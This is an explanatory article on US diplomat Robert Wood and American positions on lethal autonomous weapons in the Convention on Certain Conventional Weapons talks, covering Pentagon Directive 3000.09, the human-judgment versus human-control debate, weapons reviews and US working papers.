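# Robert Wood and US positions on lethal autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

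## Robert Wood's post in Geneva and the treaty under which the talks took place

Robert A. Wood is an American diplomat who was US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2014 to 2021. In those years governments also held separate talks in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Many states and campaign groups wanted a new treaty to ban or restrict such weapons. The United States took part in the talks and opposed any new binding treaty. Wood's name comes up in connection with that position because he was the senior American disarmament diplomat in Geneva, although other officials delivered many of the American statements.

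Wood joined the foreign service in 1988 and spent most of the next two decades in press and public affairs. His official biography, *Ambassador Robert Wood*, lists public affairs jobs in Mexico City, Lagos, Islamabad and Pretoria, then three years as deputy spokesman of the US mission to the UN in New York and four as press attaché in Berlin. He was the State Department's deputy spokesman from July 2008 to January 2010, and its acting spokesman for the first six months of the Obama administration. He moved into multilateral diplomacy in 2010 as deputy head of the US mission to the international organizations in Vienna, and became deputy head of the US mission to the European Union in Brussels in August 2013. The Senate confirmed him for Geneva on 15 July 2014 according to the official biography, but on 21 July according to McLellan (2016), *Robert A. Wood (ca. 1966- )*. From 2022 to 2025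 he was back in New York as alternate representative for special political affairs at the UN, a post with the rank of ambassador, according to Fox News.

Wood's Geneva title came from the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body of 65 states. According to the web page of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, it took its present form in 1979, and it and its predecessors negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty against nuclear test explosions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Wood (2014), in *Statement of Robert A. Wood*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the American priority in Geneva was a treaty to end production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, and that he would also handle the disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He did not mention autonomous weapons. The first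 international meeting on them took place in May 2014, after his hearing and before his confirmation.

That meeting and every later one in the series were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), not the Conference on Disarmament, which has different members, meetings and rules. Wood's official biography lists no CCW office. Besides his role at the Conference, he was responsible for biological weapons issues and sat on the commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty with Russia. His practical link to the CCW was the small American delegation, with eight officers and two support staff, which published both the US statements to CCW meetings and his own speeches to the Conference.

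### How the CCW works

The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose stated purpose is to "ban or restrict the use of specific types of weapons" that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main text bans no weapons itself. It sets out who can join, where the treaty applies and how to amend it, and leaves the restrictions to separate protocols, which each state accepts or declines individually. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. A CCW treaty on LAWS would probably be a sixth protocol. Supporters of one often cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before any army widely used such weapons.

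The states that have joined the treaty, called High Contracting Parties, meet every year to settle the budget and the next year's work. About every five years they hold a Review Conference, the treaty's main decision-making meeting. They assign detailed discussion of a subject to a subordinate body, under a short text called a mandate that sets what the body may discuss and for how long. For LAWS, this body was at first an informal meeting of experts and then, from 2017, a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by the nonpartisan US Congressional Research Service, the chair drafts a report on each session, with conclusions and recommendations, and the states adopt the final version by consensus.

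Consensus in this setting means that no state formally objects, and there is no vote. When a group's mandate runs out, for example, the parties have to agree to renew it. If a majority wants the new text to instruct the group to "negotiate" a protocol, but one government will accept only "discuss" or "consider", either the chair weakens the wording until that government drops its objection, or the mandate lapses and the talks stop. The most reluctant state therefore has a large say in what the group may do. It can often get its way without openly blocking a decision, by telling the chair in advance what it will not accept.

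The consensus rule protected American policy in the CCW talks on LAWS, but Wood knew that it had frustrated American policy in the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. In his Senate statement, he named Pakistan as the member that had resisted the start of the fissile material negotiations the United States wanted.

The protection is limited, however, because a state that blocks a decision inside the CCW cannot stop other states from meeting elsewhere. Governments that had lost patience with the CCW negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside it, and the United States joined neither. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority vote. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they can start a discussion that no single government can veto. States are formally equal under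 the consensus rule, but the Congressional Research Service expected the United States, Russia and China, as leading military powers, to have particular influence over the talks' direction. A protocol that all three refused to join would leave out some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States began discussing LAWS without an agreed definition, and they still have not agreed on a legal one. In November 2024, the GGE reached provisional consensus on a working description of LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". In March 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that international forums still used no agreed definition. The CCW discussions exclude existing weapons, so diplomats call any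 proposed ban "preemptive".

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself in the attack. Its crew sets a search area and launches it. The Harpy flies to the area, circles, and scans for emissions from enemy radars. When it detects a radar of the kind it is built to attack, it dives. People decide when to launch it, where it will search and for what sort of target, but nobody picks the particular radar it hits or approves the dive. The manufacturer calls the weapon fully autonomous, and some analysts count it as a LAWS. Israel has reportedly exported it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

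With another kind of missile, the operator sees one radar on a screen, locks on to it and fires. The missile may fly as unattended as the Harpy and may steer itself all the way down, but a person chose that radar. The definition depends on who selected the target, not on how sophisticated the electronics are or whether there is a pilot.

### The Pentagon's directive

American policy makes the same distinction in Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order that Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter first signed on 21 November 2012 (Breaking Defense, 2023). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, as long as they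 can attack without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a particular model of tank is not. An operator who sends a munition to look for any tank of a given model has therefore not selected a target in the Pentagon's sense, and on that reading the Harpy counts as autonomous.

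The directive creates an approval process and does not prohibit any type of weapon. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. The weapon is reviewed again before it enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, provided that they fire at objects and not at people, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for instance) against equipment.

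Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they are technically able to act autonomously. The directive allows this because the word "intended" makes the classification depend partly on how the armed forces mean to use a weapon, not only on what it can do. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, accept the Pentagon's functional test but argue that officials still apply it to drones and munitions, when the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may be making the decision that matters.

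The 2023 revision barely changed the core definition. The 2012 text, from which the Federation of American Scientists published extracts at the time, referred to a "human operator", while the newer text says only "operator". The meaning is essentially the same, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. A larger change may follow from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year thereafter. Tan described the update as still pending on 24 July, and the January 2023 text remains the last confirmed version. The 2012 version was in force throughout Wood's years in Geneva.

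### Judgment and control

Both versions of the directive require designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American delegates used the same phrase in Geneva. Campaigners and many states prefer "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into use in 2013. Supporters of that phrase want it written into law.

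Much of the dispute is about the difference between the two phrases, although they sound similar. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand, by deciding that a weapon suits a task and that the area contains nothing it might wrongly attack. Control suggests that a person can still direct the weapon while it is operating, or at least knows enough about the particular target, place and time to answer for that attack. A commander who launches a Harpy over an area that holds only enemy air defences could reasonably claim to have exercised appropriate judgment. Whether the commander also had meaningful control depends on the definition, and under the more demanding definitions the commander did not.

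Neither phrase is precise. "Appropriate" lets the standard vary with the weapon and the situation. Its defenders see this as a merit, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a weapon has failed to meet the standard. Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the American phrase has never had a clear definition. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would keep the phrase but add specific requirements, including human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and records of how it chose its targets. If Congress passed the draft, the American standard would move somewhat closer to what advocates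 of control have asked for, though Liang thought its prospects uncertain.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That phrase usually means that a human approves each attack, but the directive expressly allows weapons that attack without such approval, once senior officials have cleared the weapons.

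### How a US position reaches the room

US positions at CCW meetings are set in Washington. On LAWS, the State Department, which conducts the diplomacy, has to agree on a position with the Pentagon, which owns the weapons and wrote the directive. The National Security Council staff can step in where the two differ. The agreed position goes to Geneva as instructions that set out points to make, wording the delegation may accept and wording it must refuse. The delegates have some freedom over tactics, such as when to speak and whom to talk to in the corridor, but very little over substance. The ambassador may read out the statement, but on a technical or legal point a State Department lawyer or another official often does.

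The US delegation's web page lists six American statements to the GGE session of September 2020, an opening statement and one for each of five agenda items, without naming a speaker. Elsewhere on the page, Wood's name appears in the titles of several entries on nuclear matters and in the summaries of some on biological weapons. When the record doesn't name a speaker, as with the GGE statements, it is safer to attribute the statement to the US delegation than to Wood, even though he was ambassador at the time.

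Even the statements that Wood certainly delivered are evidence of what his government had decided, and only weak evidence of what he thought. In February 2014, as President Obama's nominee, he told senators that the United States sought the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons and would get there step by step. By the autumn of 2018 he was presenting the Trump administration's initiative on "Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament" to the First Committee, with the emphasis on how states perceive threats to their security. The speeches do not establish whether he agreed with both approaches, one of them, or neither. He sometimes explicitly attributed a position to his government, as when he protested in Geneva against Venezuela's representative and took the floor to record "my government's strong opposition".

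## What Wood himself said about autonomous weapons

Wood discussed lethal autonomous weapons in at least two speeches to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly in New York. The October 2014 speech has a paragraph on the subject, and the October 2017 speech has a few lines about the meeting schedule. In July 2021 he also spoke to journalists in Geneva about China's interest in nuclear weapons that a news agency called autonomous, but the CCW talks concern a different kind of weapon.

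### The statement of October 2014

Wood addressed the First Committee's debate on conventional weapons on 22 October 2014, about three months after the Senate confirmed him. *69th UNGA First Committee Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (Wood, 2014) covered separate issues in turn, from the Arms Trade Treaty to shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, with LAWS and the CCW taken together.

Wood began with the expert meeting that CCW states had held in May. He said the United States was "pleased with the high level of interest and wide participation", and he thought the meeting had allowed states to start educating themselves and each other, but he did not endorse any proposal made there.

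He then said that it was "useful to continue this discussion in the framework of the CCW", and that the United States was working with the other parties on a mandate for 2015. He was speaking to a committee that decides by majority vote, whereas the CCW decides by consensus, which allows the United States to block a decision. He did not give this as his reason for preferring the CCW. He said that the CCW had been able to bring together states with different security concerns. That is true, partly because states with large armies take part more readily when the others cannot outvote them.

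Wood said of the talks that it was "still too early to determine where these discussions might or should lead", declining both to predict a treaty and to say whether the United States would accept one. The US had taken this position before his appointment. In an interview on 20 May 2014, Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch welcomed the expert meeting's attention to meaningful human control as a step toward extending the CCW to lethal autonomous systems. A US official replied the next day, in an e-mail quoted by the Arms Control Association, that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading".

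The last sentence of the paragraph is the hardest to interpret. Wood suggested that more expert discussions, on the challenges of autonomy and on thorough weapons reviews, could "support a framework" for dealing with states' worries about new weapons. A weapons review is a state's own check that a weapon is lawful and works as intended. On one reading, these reviews would be the framework, with each state examining its own weapons, perhaps following practices it had compared with those of other states. On a looser reading, reviews are one topic for the experts, and states would work out the framework later, conceivably even as a protocol. The first reading fits better with the US refusal to accept a binding treaty, but Wood's wording allows either.

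He also described the weapons as systems with "varying degrees of autonomy". This class is wider than LAWS because it includes semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators choose the targets. A wider class makes it harder to define which weapons a ban would forbid. A review procedure avoids this problem because it can apply to any weapon. Wood did not make this argument, and he may have used the broad phrase only because nobody had agreed on a narrow one.

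Wood listed "policy, technical, legal and operational" challenges. He did not include ethics, whereas the French delegate listed "ethical" issues in the same debate a year later. The omission should not be given much weight, because a later US delegation statement accepted that the CCW talks should cover moral and ethical issues, provided that everyone kept them distinct from legal requirements. Wood also left out the Pentagon's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, although the directive containing it was then nearly two years old.

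In the same speech, Wood was more specific about anti-personnel landmines than about LAWS. He recounted promises that the United States had announced in June and September of that year: it would not produce or acquire any anti-personnel landmines that failed to comply with the 1997 ban, would not use them outside the Korean Peninsula, and would destroy the stocks it did not need for the defence of South Korea. He also said that it would look for ways to join the ban eventually. Other governments could check later American conduct against those promises. On LAWS, he committed the United States only to supporting further talks in the CCW and helping to write the next mandate. He did not promise to give up any weapon or to limit research or use, and he left open the definition of LAWS, the human role in using them and the form of any rules.

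### The First Committee after 2014

Wood was not the regular American speaker on LAWS. His colleague Michael W. Meier gave the US opening statement at the first CCW expert meeting after Wood's appointment, in Geneva on 13 April 2015 (Meier 2015, *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*). The US mission's list of its CCW statements up to January 2017 has several headings on LAWS, none of which names Wood. The only item headed with his name is about chemical and biological terrorism. The heading of his general debate speech of 9 October 2020 lists no CCW post among his titles (Wood 2020, *United Nations First Committee*). This division of labour probably explains why he said so little about LAWS.

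In the First Committee, too, officials other than Wood sometimes gave the US statement on conventional weapons. The United Nations verbatim record for 26 October 2015 lists the American speaker as "Mr. Buck", and the UN press summary, *Worrying Trends on ‘Conventional Weapons Horizon’, Speaker Tells First Committee*, gives his full name, Christopher L. Buck. He devoted one sentence to LAWS, saying that CCW states had continued "important discussions" on them and on improvised explosive devices. He did not respond to Pakistan's ambassador, Tehmina Janjua, who had spoken immediately before him and had called LAWS unethical by nature and demanded a preemptive ban, with a moratorium in the meantime for states already developing them.

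Tracy Hall spoke for the United States on 20 October 2016. The United Nations' *Spotlighting Human Costs of Wide-spread Arms Transfers* summarizes Hall's remarks on the UN's register of arms transfers and on mine clearance, but does not mention LAWS. This is weak evidence that Hall did not discuss them, because these summaries are short and the UN does not treat them as official records. The summary of Buck's speech also omits LAWS, although the verbatim record shows that he mentioned them.

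Wood gave the conventional weapons statement himself on 18 October 2017. The Review Conference of December 2016 had created the GGE, but the talks ran out of money because some states had fallen behind on their CCW contributions over several years. The organizers cancelled the group's first session. In the verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 17th meeting* (2017), Wood said the United States was "deeply disappointed". He complained that the parties had lost their planned discussions on improvised explosive devices and had been forced to cut the GGE's meeting time from ten days to five. He urged all of them to pay on time so that "that important work" could continue.

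Many governments shared the complaint. Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand all raised the funding problem during the same session, according to *Outreach at the UN in New York*, in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban, collected statements on the subject. Wood's remark still set the American position apart from Russia's. Two days later, Russia's delegate told the committee that his government was not enthusiastic about discussing LAWS, which he called "quite a premature topic". The United States had called only a decision about the outcome of the discussion premature, and now wanted the lost days restored.

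Wood did not say what the GGE should do with those days. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted at least four weeks of meetings in 2018 to prepare for negotiating a protocol. The British delegate, who spoke just before Wood, said that LAWS did not exist and might never exist, and that under the British definition any such system would break IHL. Wood offered no definition and no view on legality. The campaign counted the United States among 34 states that had raised the subject by 24 October, but it counted an expression of regret about meeting days the same way as a call for a ban.

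Wood also said in the 2017 speech that the United States looked forward to continuing its work on the Arms Trade Treaty the following year. *U.S. Signals Shift at UN First Committee* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that, at the same session, the American delegation abstained on a resolution welcoming that treaty, which it had supported a year before. Wood's kind words about the GGE are similarly poor evidence of what the United States would accept from it.

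Wood also briefed the press on 2 November 2017. The State Department (2017) described the briefing in one line as an update on American priorities in the First Committee. *Foreign Press Center Briefing on U.S. Priorities in the UN First Committee* (State Department, 2019) describes a similar event with him on 7 October 2019. Neither description mentions LAWS, but both are too short to show whether a journalist asked about LAWS.

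By the autumn of 2018 the GGE had produced a first set of guiding principles, which Ireland's delegate welcomed on 29 October (United Nations, *First Committee 20th meeting*, 2018). Wood spoke the next day in a separate debate, where he presented the Trump administration's nuclear disarmament initiative (Wood, *Thematic Discussion on Regional Disarmament and Security*, 2018). Buck and Hall gave the conventional weapons statements of 2015 and 2016, so Wood's rank alone is not enough reason to credit him with those of 2018 and 2019.

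### China and "autonomous" nuclear weapons

In his last year in Geneva, Wood made a remark about Chinese missile silos that a reader could easily mistake for a comment on LAWS. The Washington Post had reported that China was building 119 silos in a desert near the northwestern city of Yumen. Wood told journalists that this was of "great concern", according to Larson (2021), who covered the briefing for the news agency AFP. The agencies dated his comments only to "Thursday"; DW's *China is upgrading its nukes, says US diplomat* (2021) appeared that day, 8 July 2021.

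AP's *U.S. Envoy Warns China 'Looking at' New Nuclear Technologies* reports that Wood said China was "looking at" naval and aerial autonomous nuclear weapons systems but had not yet developed them. "Looking at" is a direct quotation, but "autonomous" is AP's wording, and Wood may or may not have used the term. AP also quotes him on "nuclear-powered delivery systems", like those Russia was pursuing, and gives underwater drones and cruise missiles with nuclear engines as examples.

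A nuclear-powered weapon can travel very far and may have to navigate on its own. Asia Times wrote that a Russian drone of this type could cross the North Atlantic "autonomously" after its launch in the Arctic. If a crew sent such a drone to a particular port, it might steer itself for days without contact, but it would fall outside the working description of LAWS in the CCW talks, despite its nuclear warhead, because people chose the target. The Harpy could fall within that description because it selects which radar to attack. So could a nuclear drone that chose its own target, but nothing in Wood's quoted remarks indicates that he had one in mind.

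His concern also differed from those debated in the CCW, where governments argue about whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible when it fails. Wood was worried about strategic stability, meaning the conditions that keep nuclear powers from attacking each other or racing to build more weapons. He wanted China to discuss the matter directly with the United States, and did not suggest that the CCW should deal with it. He pointed out that Washington and Moscow already had ways of discussing such weapons.

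Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, told AP that he had not heard another US official make the claim about China. He was not surprised that China would explore technologies it saw others working on, but he said it often develops a weapon technology without deploying it.

### The wording Wood shared with other officials

Much of what Wood read to the First Committee was standard US text, which someone in Washington evidently revised each year for whoever led the delegation. In 2014 he valued the CCW as an instrument "able to bring together states with diverse national security concerns". Buck used almost the same words in 2015, and Wood used them again in 2017, after Donald Trump had succeeded Barack Obama as president. The passages on shoulder-fired missiles also match, except for the number the United States had helped to destroy, given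 as more than 33,500 in 2014, 34,000 in 2015 and 38,000 in 2017.

Obama sent Wood to Geneva, Trump kept him there, and Joe Biden nominated him for the New York post. Wood testified for that post on 23 June 2022 (Wood 2022, *Statement of Ambassador Robert A. Wood*). His two speeches on LAWS date from the Obama and Trump presidencies and show that the United States supported talks in the CCW under both, at least until late 2017.

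Wood did not say in either speech that the United States opposed a treaty on LAWS, so the speeches are poor evidence for the position people most often associate with him. Neither Buck's statement nor Wood's 2017 statement repeats the 2014 remark that it was too early to judge the outcome, or the suggestion about a framework. This does not necessarily mean that the policy had changed. From April 2015, American delegates were giving long statements on LAWS at the expert meetings in Geneva, so they had less reason to explain the policy in a speech that also had to cover landmines and missiles.

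## The case the US delegation made in statements and working papers

The US delegation argued against a new treaty in statements to CCW meetings from 2014 onwards and in five working papers submitted between November 2017 and March 2019. It said that IHL already governs autonomous weapons, that human judgment matters more than manual control of each shot, that national reviews can catch unlawful or unreliable weapons, that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians, and that it was too early to define or ban weapons still in development. Michael Meier, a State Department lawyer then in his tenth year of CCW meetings, delivered the opening statements in November 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. The working papers and the 2020 statements name no individual.

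### Existing law and the accountability gap

The delegation's legal argument was that a weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it, and that no provision of IHL specifically prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons. The delegation stated the general rule on 16 April 2015, in the United States' *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015).

In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a November 2017 working paper (CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.6) with the same title as the Pentagon's directive, the United States argued that the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm bind states and people, not machines. The person using a weapon, rather than the weapon itself, must therefore judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and must not attack if it would be. The delegation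 pointed out that armies have fired homing missiles for many years without anyone requiring the missiles to make legal decisions. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (September 2020), it concluded that international humanitarian law contains no requirement for "human control" as such.

In August 2018, Noel Sharkey disputed the optimism behind this view on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018). He saw "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would be able to comply with IHL in the future. The American argument depends on a commander predicting what the machine will do, rather than on the machine complying by itself, but Sharkey's doubt applies to that prediction too.

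Human Rights Watch raised a harder objection in April 2016. A court can presumably convict someone who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime. But if the weapon unexpectedly attacks civilians, no human chose the target, and nobody can punish the machine. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known of them, and they could not have known of an unforeseeable attack. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult, because American defence contractors generally have immunity and foreign victims can rarely afford a lawsuit. Human Rights Watch called this an accountability gap and proposed a ban to prevent it.

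The United States denied that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018, CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.4) states that machines are "not intervening moral agents", so operators and commanders stay responsible for their decision to use the weapon. The 2017 paper stated that developers guilty of wrongdoing could be held accountable, at least under domestic law. But it also stated that mere accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians, and that commanders must be judged on what they knew at the time.

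The United States and Human Rights Watch therefore largely agree that no individual would be guilty if the commander took proper care. The United States sees this as how the law treats any accident in war, while Human Rights Watch considers it a reason to keep such weapons out of use.

### Judgment before the attack

At the April 2016 meeting, the delegation objected to the phrase "meaningful human control". In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) said that many delegations and experts had found it subjective and hard to understand. He preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because people shape a weapon throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack.

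The human-machine paper of August 2018 gave the fullest explanation. It said an operator could have complete manual control of a weapon but exercise almost no judgment, pressing the button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike. It also said automation can take control away from people and still do what they want. The US Air Force has a system that takes the controls when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns them once the danger has passed. The Phalanx gun can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

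According to the United States, people exercise judgment over autonomous weapons mainly through preparation. Engineers test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to confuse it. Operators train on it, and its displays must show them what it is doing and how to turn it off. Its designers can confine it to an area that is itself a military target, such as an enemy headquarters, or set it to respond only to signals that civilian objects generally do not emit, such as military radar signals.

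Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, made a similar point in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, a State Department paper of 20 April 2020. He described a fighter pilot whose computer warns that an enemy aircraft is about to fire. The pilot makes the final decision but cannot see the enemy and has to trust sensors and software that other people designed. Ford concluded that human judgment during development and deployment may often matter more for compliance with IHL than control at any given moment.

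The vagueness of "appropriate" drew criticism in Geneva too. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reported in April 2016 that it was unclear how much judgment the United States thought an individual attack needed. Elke Schwarz, in another statement for ICRAC (2018), listed "appropriate human judgement" among the "broad, brush-stroke terms" she was glad to see states abandon. The American wording was also unusual. In April 2018 Human Rights Watch (2018) found that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force and that most used the words "human control".

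The United States answered that the flexibility was deliberate, and that the right amount of human involvement could differ even between functions of one weapon. This is a good reason not to impose the same procedure on a missile defence gun and a bomber, but it does not explain why there could be no minimum level of involvement for particular kinds of attack. The delegation proposed none, though its own example of the reflexive operator shows the need for one. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write that Israeli operators in Gaza often spent only twenty seconds on each computer-generated target. They acknowledge that American doctrine differs, but warn that flexible judgment can become nominal oversight when targets come too fast.

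### What a weapons review can catch

The delegation offered a practical alternative to a treaty from the start. Meier (2014), in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, suggested that states compare how they review new weapons and agree on best practices, possibly in time for the 2016 Review Conference. In April 2016 Meier asked for a non-binding document on the subject and said the document would not endorse the development of LAWS.

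In an American legal review, lawyers ask whether a treaty or customary law forbids the weapon in all circumstances. Part of this test is whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could use it in line with the principles of distinction and proportionality. A missile that randomly hit civilian objects would fail. Lawyers can answer most other questions about targets only when they know the facts of a particular operation. In the 2017 paper, though, the United States noted that lawyers can consider some of these questions early for autonomous weapons, because engineers program the weapon's behaviour in advance.

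The test is easy to pass, since even a weapon that is lawful only in an empty desert can meet it. The United States relied on training, doctrine and rules of engagement to keep such a weapon out of a city. In 2019 it acknowledged that using a weapon in ways its developers had not foreseen could create unanticipated problems. The human-machine paper also referred to Patriot air defence missiles that had accidentally shot down friendly aircraft. The United States concluded that operator error often causes such failures and that better training can prevent them. The accidents also show that the safe use of a weapon depends heavily on its operators after it enters service.

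The more basic complaint was that each state would be checking itself. After the April 2015 meeting, an article in the online journal Just Security (2015) called national reviews helpful but no substitute for international rules, and quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross to the same effect. The American legal position weakened the safeguard further. The duty to review new weapons is in Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the United States has not joined that protocol. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) called reviews good practice but denied that Article 36 reflected customary law. The United States wanted states to share their review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Ford wrote that he knew of no persuasive evidence that reviews were inherently unable to deal with LAWS. That leaves open how an outsider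 could tell whether a government had reviewed a weapon honestly.

### Could autonomy reduce civilian harm?

The US working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.4) listed five ways these technologies could protect civilians. It is dated 3 April 2018, although later US papers give the date as 28 March. The last column of the table below applies the Pentagon's own test of autonomy to the examples.

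| Way of reducing harm | Examples | Does the machine select the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions that disable or destroy themselves | Anti-aircraft rounds that self-destruct after missing | No |
| Better awareness of civilians | Software that searches hours of surveillance video | No |
| Better estimates of an attack's effects | Programs that estimate civilian damage in minutes instead of hours or days | No |
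| Automated targeting | Guided missiles; submunitions that detect tanks | Sometimes |
| Less need for immediate return fire | Scouting robots, gunfire detectors, automatic defences against rockets | Only in the automatic defences |

Most of these benefits would survive a ban on weapons that select their own targets. Thompson Chengeta told the GGE in April 2018, in a third statement for ICRAC (2018), that a ban would not harm socially beneficial uses of autonomy and would direct more specialists to them. One of the most striking American examples supports him. During the Vietnam War, US aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge for seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence for the value of precision, but people had chosen the bridge as the target, so such a ban would not have covered the bombs. The delegation had noted in another working paper a few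 months earlier that the Pentagon's directive does not apply to laser-guided munitions.

The American reply is stronger where the alternative is a cruder weapon. The United States compared the CBU-105 bomb, whose submunitions search for tanks and armoured vehicles, with cluster bombs that scatter unguided explosives. In 2019 it suggested that a weapon able to attack enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage. In the 2018 paper, it also predicted entirely new ways of protecting civilians and urged states to encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it. A narrow treaty might rule out some weapon that would have saved lives, but nobody can yet compare that weapon's performance with that of the weapons it would replace.

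The United States wrote that smart weapons "have been shown to reduce risks" to civilians, but the evidence in its papers does not settle whether they do. The footnotes cite mostly manufacturers, military websites and press articles, and the papers give no error rates from combat or from independent tests. Position papers are reliable evidence of the reasons a government offered, but they cannot establish that a weapon works as described.

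The examples also come from existing weapons, including several that the delegation had said were not LAWS. In 2016, Meier excluded homing munitions and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) proposed using lessons from existing semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to address concerns about future ones. Experience with missiles that attack targets chosen by people may be a poor guide to weapons that select their own targets.

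### A defence against rockets, step by step

*Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2019 US working paper (CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.5), describes three uses of autonomy. An operator may fire a missile at a particular missile launcher and let the missile's sensors guide it there. A radar may calculate where shells came from to help an officer decide what to hit. Or a commander may switch on a weapon that will attack targets nobody yet knows about, such as an active protection system, which shoots down incoming projectiles.

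Suppose a commander expects rocket attacks on an outpost near a village. Once a soldier switches on the weapon system, its sensors track objects in the air, its software classifies one of them as a rocket, and the system fires at it. The commander decides beforehand whether the threat justifies using the system, where to put it, whether to trust it given its test results, what ammunition to load and whether to warn civilian aircraft, but never selects that particular rocket. Someone must also watch the system while it runs and be ready to stop it.

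In the American analysis, the commander complies with the principle of distinction by intending to hit only incoming projectiles with a system that reliably does so. Proportionality depends on whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the protection gained. This assessment must include how many civilians will be nearby during the whole time the system is on.

The US delegation argued that a defensive system that destroys incoming rockets could reduce civilian harm in several ways. A rocket it destroys cannot stray into a village. Because the soldiers it protects are safer, they have more time to think before they shell the launch site, which may be among houses. Rounds that self-destruct are also less dangerous when they miss.

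The harm could be greater if the system mistook a light aircraft for a rocket, if debris fell on the village, or if refugees arrived after the commander's assessment. The Congressional Research Service (2020) cites the analyst Paul Scharre on other dangers, including hacking, enemy manipulation and software errors, and adds that autonomy could increase them.

The United States wrote that it could be reasonable for people making an urgent decision to rely on a machine's assessment if other information agreed and the rate of "false positives", harmless objects that the machine takes for targets, was very low. But a low rate can still produce many mistakes. In an invented example, if 10,000 harmless objects passed the outpost in a month and the system misjudged one in a thousand, it would fire at ten of them. If there were also ten real rockets, half of its targets would be harmless. The American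 paper contained no real figures.

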